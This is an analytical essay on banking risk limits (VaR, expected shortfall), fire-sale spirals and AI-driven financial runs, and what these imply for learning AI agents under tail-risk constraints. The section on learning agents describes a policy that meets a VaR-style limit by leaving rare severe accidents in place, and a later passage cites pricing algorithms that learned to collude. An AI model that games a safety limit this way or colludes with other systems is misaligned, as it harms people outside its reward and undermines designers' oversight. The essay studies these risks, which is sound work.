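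The Committee replaced VaR, the 1% quantile, with expected shortfall, the average of the worst 2.5% of outcomes. For normally distributed losses the two are almost the same, at about 2.33 standard deviations, so the change was not meant to make banks hold much more capital against ordinary risks. Unlike VaR, expected shortfall depends on the size of extreme losses. For the trade that can lose 200, VaR shows no loss and expected shortfall shows a loss of 71. If the possible loss rises to 2,000, VaR still shows none and expected shortfall shows 719.

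Expected shortfall cannot account for a loss that the model omits. Banks estimate it from past prices, and 60 months of results from this trade would include no loss 58% of the time. The estimated expected shortfall would then be a gain of 1, the same as the VaR. The Committee describes a real case from before the crisis, when the prices of some structured credit products, which bundle loans together, had barely moved. Banks and regulators knew the products were hard to sell, but a model based on their price history showed little risk.

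The Committee therefore added protections that don't depend on the choice of risk measure:

- Banks must calculate expected shortfall for a period of severe market stress, so that a few calm years can't lower it.
- The old rules assumed that a bank could sell or hedge any position within ten days. The new ones assume up to 120 days for the least liquid.
- Banks may no longer use their own models for securitised products.
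- Risks for which price data are too poor to support a model require separate capital.

The final standard appeared in January 2016, and national supervisors were to apply it by January 2019, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Revised market risk framework* (2017). Many supervisors are years late. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reported in May that the American version had no deadline, and *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that the European Union was still settling its rules in December.

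Banks can also avoid modelling expected shortfall themselves by using a standardised approach, in which regulators set the risk weights. Wood (2026) reports in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* that Bank of Montreal and UBS, which are already under the new rules, both did this. So there is far less experience of how banks behave when expected shortfall is the target than when VaR is.

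### Limits on traders who don't bear the loss

Expected-shortfall limits may also fail. Basak and Shapiro assume an investor who bears every loss, but a trader who ruins a bank loses only a job and a reputation. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, prove that in many standard market models an expected-shortfall limit doesn't constrain such a trader at all.

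The trader evades the limit by making the disaster both rarer and larger. In the table, the trader gains 100 unless the disaster happens, and the limit requires the worst 1% of outcomes to average at least −10.

| Chance of disaster | Loss in a disaster | Average of the worst 1% | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | −10 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,900 | −10 | 11,881 |
| 0.001% | 109,900 | −10 | 120,780 |

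All three positions just meet the limit. The trader, who can't lose more than their job, prefers the last. The trader funds its steady gain of 100 by selling other investors protection against the disaster. In these market models, the price of that protection per unit of probability rises without limit as the states it covers become worse, so selling protection against a rare enough disaster can fund any gain.

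The last column shows the average squared loss. A limit on this average would stop the trader, because squaring the losses makes a rarer and larger disaster count for more. Armstrong and Brigo prove that limits based on a concave utility function of this kind work under modest conditions.

Later papers differ on how general the problem is. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) finds the problem outside the idealized markets of the original proof. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) finds that VaR and expected shortfall become useful again if the limit applies throughout the trading period instead of once at the start.

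Chen, Stadje and Zhang (2020), in *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall in non-concave optimization*, study a firm that cares only about what remains after paying its debts, and whose wealth can't fall below zero. Both a VaR limit and an expected-loss limit make this firm less likely to default. But both limits can lead it to choose the same portfolio, which is worth nothing if the firm defaults, so its creditors would lose everything. Basak and Shapiro's case for limiting expected loss therefore depends on the investor caring about the losses.

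### What carries over to learning agents

Designers impose the equivalent of a VaR limit when they train an agent to maximize average reward and allow its damage score to exceed 25 in at most 1% of runs. A policy that scores 1,000 in 0.9% of its runs meets this limit. If making those accidents less severe would lower the reward even slightly, training tends to leave them as they are. Training reinforces whatever earns more reward within the limit, so this can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone. Using VaR as the objective encourages the same behaviour, which is why Embrechts and colleagues found that it loses its robustness when investors optimize it.

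A CVaR limit is much harder to exploit. If the average cost of the worst 1% of runs can't exceed 25, and costs can't be negative, a cost of 1,000 can occur in at most one run in 4,000, compared with almost one in 100 under the VaR limit.

An agent can resemble the trader with limited liability if designers clip its rewards or end a run after an accident. But to get around a CVaR limit, the trader also needs a market that pays ever more for protection against ever rarer disasters, and few training environments have anything similar. Many also cap the loss in a single run. Armstrong and Brigo's result is therefore probably less of a concern for agents with a CVaR limit than for banks with one.

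Neither limit affects harm outside the measured return. The Basel Committee dealt with losses that its models omitted by taking some products out of the models and setting separate capital charges for others. Designers could similarly require human approval for actions whose effects the reward can't measure. But they would have to know which actions those are, and the Committee drew up its own list only after the crisis revealed what the models left out.

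## Whether individually cautious agents make a shared system less stable

A limit on tail risk can work as intended at every bank and still make the market they share more dangerous. When a bank sells assets to get back under its limit, their price falls for everyone who holds them, which may push other banks over their own limits. Economists call risk endogenous when such reactions create it and exogenous when it comes from outside. In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson (2024) compares endogenous risk to poker, where a player's choices affect what happens next, and exogenous risk to roulette, where they don't.

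### How one forced sale leads to another

Suppose a bank has assets of 100, of which it financed 90 with debt and 10 with equity, its owners' money. Its VaR may not exceed its equity, so

largest permitted assets = equity / (VaR as a share of assets)

The bank may hold all 100 while VaR is 10% of assets. Then markets become more volatile, and its risk model raises VaR to 12.5%. The assets haven't lost any value yet, but the limit is now 10/0.125 = 80, so the bank sells 20 and repays debt. Other banks do the same, and the price falls by 2.5%. The remaining assets are now worth 78 and equity is 8, which lowers the limit to 64, so the bank has to sell another 14.

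If prices keep falling in proportion to sales, the rest of the spiral looks like this.

| Round | Permitted assets | Sale | Fall in price | Equity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 2.5% | 8.0 |
| 2 | 64 | 14 | 1.75% | 6.9 |
| 3 | 55 | 7.8 | 0.98% | 6.3 |
| All rounds | 47.4 | 48.5 | 5.9% | 5.9 |

The bank ends up with less than half its assets and loses 41% of its equity, although only a risk estimate has changed. Each unit of equity it loses lowers the limit on its assets by 8 and their value by 1, so it has to sell another 7. Each round of sales is smaller than the last here because the bank has fewer assets left to fall in value. If the first sale had lowered the price by more than about 3.6%, the second sale would have been larger than the first.

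A loss can start the same cycle of sales and falling prices even if measured risk does not change. In an example from Danielsson, a bank may hold assets worth up to five times its equity. It starts with $200 of equity and 100 assets priced at $10 each. If the price falls to $9, the bank's equity halves, and the sales it makes to get back within the limit push the price down to $8.49. The bank's own sales therefore cause about a third of the total fall.

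Most of the damage from a forced sale is an omitted harm, because a bank's VaR covers only its own losses. Suppose ten identical banks each sell 20, and each bank's sale lowers the price by 0.25%. One bank's sale then costs that bank 0.2 on the 80 it keeps, and costs the other nine a total of 1.8. Its VaR leaves out 90% of the banks' losses from the sale, as well as any harm to people outside the banks, such as borrowers who can no longer get a loan. VoxEU's *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk* calls it a fallacy of composition to believe that sound banks add up to a sound system, since steps that make one institution sounder may weaken others.

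A bank that understood all this would still sell, because its limit requires it to and waiting could lose it money. If the other nine banks sell first, it would get only 19.55 for assets it could have sold for 20.

### What models of limited traders predict

Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2004), in *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics*, simulated a market with and without a value-at-risk (VaR) limit. The traders are risk-averse and choose the portfolio with the highest expected utility in the next period. They estimate risk from the variance of past returns, so a fall in prices raises measured risk and tightens the limit just when traders have made losses.

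With the limit, prices were lower on average and more volatile. In a working version of the paper, Danielsson and colleagues add that trading was less liquid and that the effects were strongest in crises. A related simulation study, *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders*, finds that price slumps were also deeper and longer.

A later model, which Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2010), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, describe, has an exact solution. Its banks are indifferent to risk, so all their caution comes from a rule that VaR can't exceed their capital. The other traders are value investors, who buy more as the price falls. Volatility depends on V, the total capital of the banks:

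volatility = σ₀ · w · e⁻ʷ · Ei(w), where w = α²δ/V

σ₀ is the volatility of a market without banks, and Ei is a standard function called the exponential integral. α is the tightness of the VaR limit, not a tail fraction, and δ is the size of the value investors, so w is large when the banks have little capital. With the settings that Danielsson and colleagues use, σ₀ is 40% a year, α²δ is 12.5 and the formula gives the following results.

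| Banks' capital | Volatility per year |
|---|---|
| 20 | 11% |
| 12 | 30% |
| 8 | 46% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 0 (no banks) | 40% |

Banks with plenty of capital buy when prices fall, which steadies the market. Once their capital drops below about 9.3, they make the market more volatile than it would be without them. At a capital of 4, a fall in price makes them sell, which lowers the price further. They also sell everything at once, so unrelated assets start to fall together.

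Risk estimates from the calm period are also misleading. A model fitted while capital was 20 would give a volatility of 11%. The banks' permitted assets are their capital divided by VaR, so a low estimate lets them borrow more just before a fall would do the most damage.

This later model compares a market whose banks are subject to a limit with one that has no banks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the limit as the 2004 simulation does. Other models give more mixed results. Zigrand and Danielsson (2001), in *What happens when you regulate risk?*, find that VaR rules make prices more volatile but make one form of systemic crisis less likely. Basak and Shapiro find that a VaR limit makes falling markets more volatile and rising ones calmer. Leippold, Trojani and Vanini (2006), in *Equilibrium impact of value-at-risk regulation*, conclude that the rules could raise or lower share volatility.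 The theoretical case that VaR limits amplify a slump is stronger than the case that they make markets more volatile in general.

In *Impact of value-at-risk models on market stability*, Llacay and Peffer simulated individual traders in a single stock. Some buy when the price is below their own estimate of the stock's value and sell when it is above. Others follow trends. A market maker raises the price when buy orders exceed sell orders and lowers it when sell orders exceed buy orders. Traders whose value-at-risk (VaR) exceeds their limit have to reduce their positions.

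The simulations produced what Llacay and Peffer call VaR cycles. When enough traders reached their limits at the same time, their trades moved the price suddenly, which raised volatility and pushed more traders over their limits. Cycles were more common when traders estimated volatility from a short period of recent prices. A short period helps a trader notice a new danger quickly, but it also makes everyone react to the same jump in prices.

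The results suggest that the danger comes less from caution itself than from caution that increases in bad times. The bank in the first example could have kept all its assets if it had started with equity of 12.5. But a reserve helps only if banks may use it in a crisis. Danielsson and colleagues repeat Charles Goodhart's story of a traveller who finds one taxi at a station late at night. The driver refuses to take the traveller because the rules require a taxi to be at the stand at all times.

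### Evidence from the crises of 1987 and 1998

The best figures come from the stock market crash of 19 October 1987, before banks had VaR limits. Many investors used portfolio insurance, a rule for selling shares as prices fall in order to cap their losses. Danielsson puts the amount they had insured at $60–90 billion, about 3% of the market's value. From Wednesday 14 October to Friday 16 October, the market fell by 10%. The rule required $12 billion of sales over those three days, but investors had sold only $4 billion. They still had the other $8 billion to sell on Monday, when share prices fell by around 23%.

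Danielsson also simulates an investor who follows such a rule. Random shocks alone would have taken the price from 100 to 84, but with the investor's sales it fell to 25. Three steps before the end, the two prices were almost equal, at 89.7 and 90.2. One step later, the price was 82.1 without the sales and 52.6 with them. Someone watching only the early prices would have had no reason to expect the crash.

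These figures show how much selling the rule required in 1987, but not how far prices would have fallen without it. Danielsson considers portfolio insurance a key reason for the crash.

Evidence from 1998 concerns VaR directly but is less precise. Russia defaulted on its debt on 17 August, and investors rushed to sell anything hard to trade. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had $6.7 billion of capital in September 1997 and had borrowed enough to hold about $126 billion of assets. Many other investors had copied its trades. Losses forced some of them to sell, which increased everyone's losses, until the Federal Reserve organized a rescue of the fund.

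A committee at the Bank for International Settlements later interviewed market participants. As Llacay and Peffer recount, all of them said that rising VaR had forced many investors to sell at once. This is strong evidence that VaR limits caused some of the selling. But we can't tell from interviews how much of the fall in prices came from the limits, the losses themselves or investors' fear. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know what each institution held, how close it was to its limit and when it sold.

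### AI and the speed of financial crises

Financial firms may come to rely on AI systems that read the same data and react within seconds. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, analyse this as a game. After a shock, each investor either runs, by selling assets or withdrawing money, or stays. Running earns 0. Staying costs c, and pays b if there is no crisis. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run reaches θ, the strength of the financial system.

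Each investor has only a rough idea of θ. One who is exactly undecided between running and staying considers every share of runners from 0 to 100% equally likely, so the chance of avoiding a crisis is θ. Staying then earns θ · b − c on average, and investors run whenever θ is below

θ* = c/b

With b = 2 and c = 1, they run if the system's strength is below 0.5.

This assumes that everyone who tries to run gets out in time. Suppose people succeed only with probability p, while AI systems always succeed and make up a share μ of investors. The threshold becomes

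θ* = (c/b) · [(1 − μ) · p + μ]

If p is 0.6, the threshold is 0.3 when all investors are human, 0.4 when half are AI systems and 0.5 when all are. A system with a strength of 0.45 would survive in the first two cases but not in the third. Speed makes crises more likely here because an investor who escapes does more damage to those who stay, which gives them more reason to run too, an effect economists call strategic complementarity.

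More accurate private information doesn't change the threshold, but it makes investors act alike, so that either nearly everyone runs or nearly everyone stays. Shared information can be worse, because if investors rely mostly on the same public data, a run and a calm market can both be self-fulfilling at the same level of strength.

The investors in this game are indifferent to risk, and caution would make their market more fragile. If each of them counted a loss three times as heavily as an equal gain, the threshold without delays would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. If each maximized CVaR at α = 0.1, it would rise to 0.95, because a 5% chance of a crisis accounts for half of the worst tenth of outcomes. In a system with a strength of 0.8, the CVaR investors would all run and earn 0, although each would have earned 1 if everyone had stayed.

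AI could also calm markets. An AI system that expects the financial system to survive a shock may stay in the market or even buy. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, suggests that central banks could commit in advance to intervene when prices fall by a set amount. AI systems that knew about the commitment would have no reason to coordinate on strategies that pay only if prices fall further. But a badly designed commitment would encourage firms to take more risk at the central bank's expense.

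*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2026) examines how features of AI could worsen known weaknesses of the financial system. Firms that build on the same few models may hold similar investments and react similarly to shocks. Such models also have little data on rare events, so many firms could underestimate the same danger and then rush to sell when they learn of it. Cecchetti and colleagues consider new capital and liquidity requirements the most urgent task, and want authorities to re-examine the circuit breakers that halt trading. They think adjusting existing rules will probably be enough.

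These are predictions about what AI could do. Cecchetti and colleagues report that banks use it most for tasks such as customer support and fraud detection, and that asset managers use it mainly to support human decisions. But Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, says the departments that manage banks' cash are already among the largest users. He warns that AI systems could coordinate without exchanging messages, because when one sells, the others treat the price change as information and sell too. Funds with the same trading strategies sold together in August 2007.

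### How far the analogy extends to other AI agents

Each part of the banking case has a rough counterpart among AI agents that work in the same place.

| Part | Banks | Other AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | VaR no higher than equity | A budget for tail cost, or CVaR as the objective |
| Shared environment | The market for assets | Roads, a warehouse or a pool of computers |
| Common model | Similar risk models and price data | Copies of one AI model, or the same reward model |
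| Outsiders who bear losses | Borrowers and savers | Other people who depend on the roads or computers |

Endogenous risk can also arise outside markets. London's Millennium Bridge swayed violently within moments of opening in June 2000 and stayed closed for the next 18 months. Danielsson explains that pedestrians adjusted their stance when the bridge moved, which pushed it further in the same direction. A thousand people walking independently would almost never fall into step, but their shared response to the bridge's movement made it almost certain that they would.

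Something similar could happen to agents that share computers. Suppose ten agents share 100 processors. Each agent needs 8 processors on most runs and 12 on a random tenth of runs, and loses 10 in reward if it gets too few. An agent can guarantee itself 12 by reserving them in advance, but this lowers its reward by 2. If no agent reserves, there are too few processors in only about one run in 6,800.

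Each reservation leaves fewer spare processors for the other agents. An agent that maximizes its average reward starts reserving only after six others have, while one that maximizes CVaR at α = 0.1 starts after four. Once four others have reserved, an agent without a reservation falls short on 22% of the runs in which it needs 12 processors, so it loses an average of 2.2 in its worst tenth of runs, more than it would lose by reserving.

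If all ten agents are cautious and four of them reserve for any reason, the rest will try to follow. Eight get 12 processors each, which leaves four for the last two agents, and at least one of those two falls short on every run. If the other six agents had maximized their average reward, none of them would have reserved, and each would have fallen short on about 2% of runs. Every cautious agent acts sensibly given what the others do, but its reward doesn't count the work that others can no longer finish. The danger is greater when the agents share a model, because they may all reserve at once if it overestimates how many processors they need.

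Agents differ from banks, whose limits tighten automatically when they lose equity or when measured risk rises. An agent trained with a fixed α has no equity, and its training may end before it meets the other agents. It would join a spiral only if it could respond to them while it works, as the agents with processors do, or if it kept learning. An agent that becomes more cautious as it uses up a safety budget is more like a bank.

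Limited liability gives a bank's owners a reason to borrow heavily in good times, which makes later forced sales larger. Most AI agents have no similar reason to build up risk beforehand. But the spiral can happen without limited liability, because it needs only a limit, a loss and a price that responds to sales.

Prices spread losses unusually quickly. When one bank sells an asset, the value of that asset immediately falls at every other bank that holds it, whereas a robot that brakes suddenly affects only the traffic around it. But low prices also attract buyers who can stop a fall, like the value investors in the model. In a shared computing system, by contrast, nobody gains by offering spare processors during a shortage unless the designers have set up some form of payment.

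Finally, banks have regulators who can halt trading and central banks that can lend in a crisis. Agents that belong to different companies may have nothing comparable. A company that runs all the agents has more power than a regulator, since it can see the whole system and change the agents' rewards. In the example, it could ban reservations. Danielsson argues that penalties don't work on AI, which doesn't fear prison or the loss of a bonus. But designers can lower an agent's reward for harming others, provided they recognize the harm.

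The traders that Llacay and Peffer simulated followed fixed rules, so their results can't show whether learning agents would develop the same behaviour. Some evidence suggests that learning agents can coordinate through what they all observe. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment by Calvano and colleagues (2020) in which algorithms that learned to set prices ended up colluding. But that experiment was about higher profits, not caution, and the market was simulated.

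The shared processors would be a better test. Researchers could train ten agents together and vary how many of them maximize CVaR instead of the average. If the analogy holds, the first cautious agent will improve its own worst runs, but each additional one will protect itself less and harm the others more, until everyone's worst runs are worse than if none had been cautious. If shortages don't increase with the number of cautious agents, the analogy fails in that setting.

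The same experiment could show which parts of the banking case matter. Researchers could give the agents either one shared forecast of demand or ten separate ones, and either a fixed α or one that falls after a loss. If shortages became common only when α fell after a loss, designers could avoid the problem by fixing each agent's level of caution in advance. Researchers should also record the delays for people whose work the agents' rewards don't count, since the agents could learn to protect one another and still leave those people waiting.
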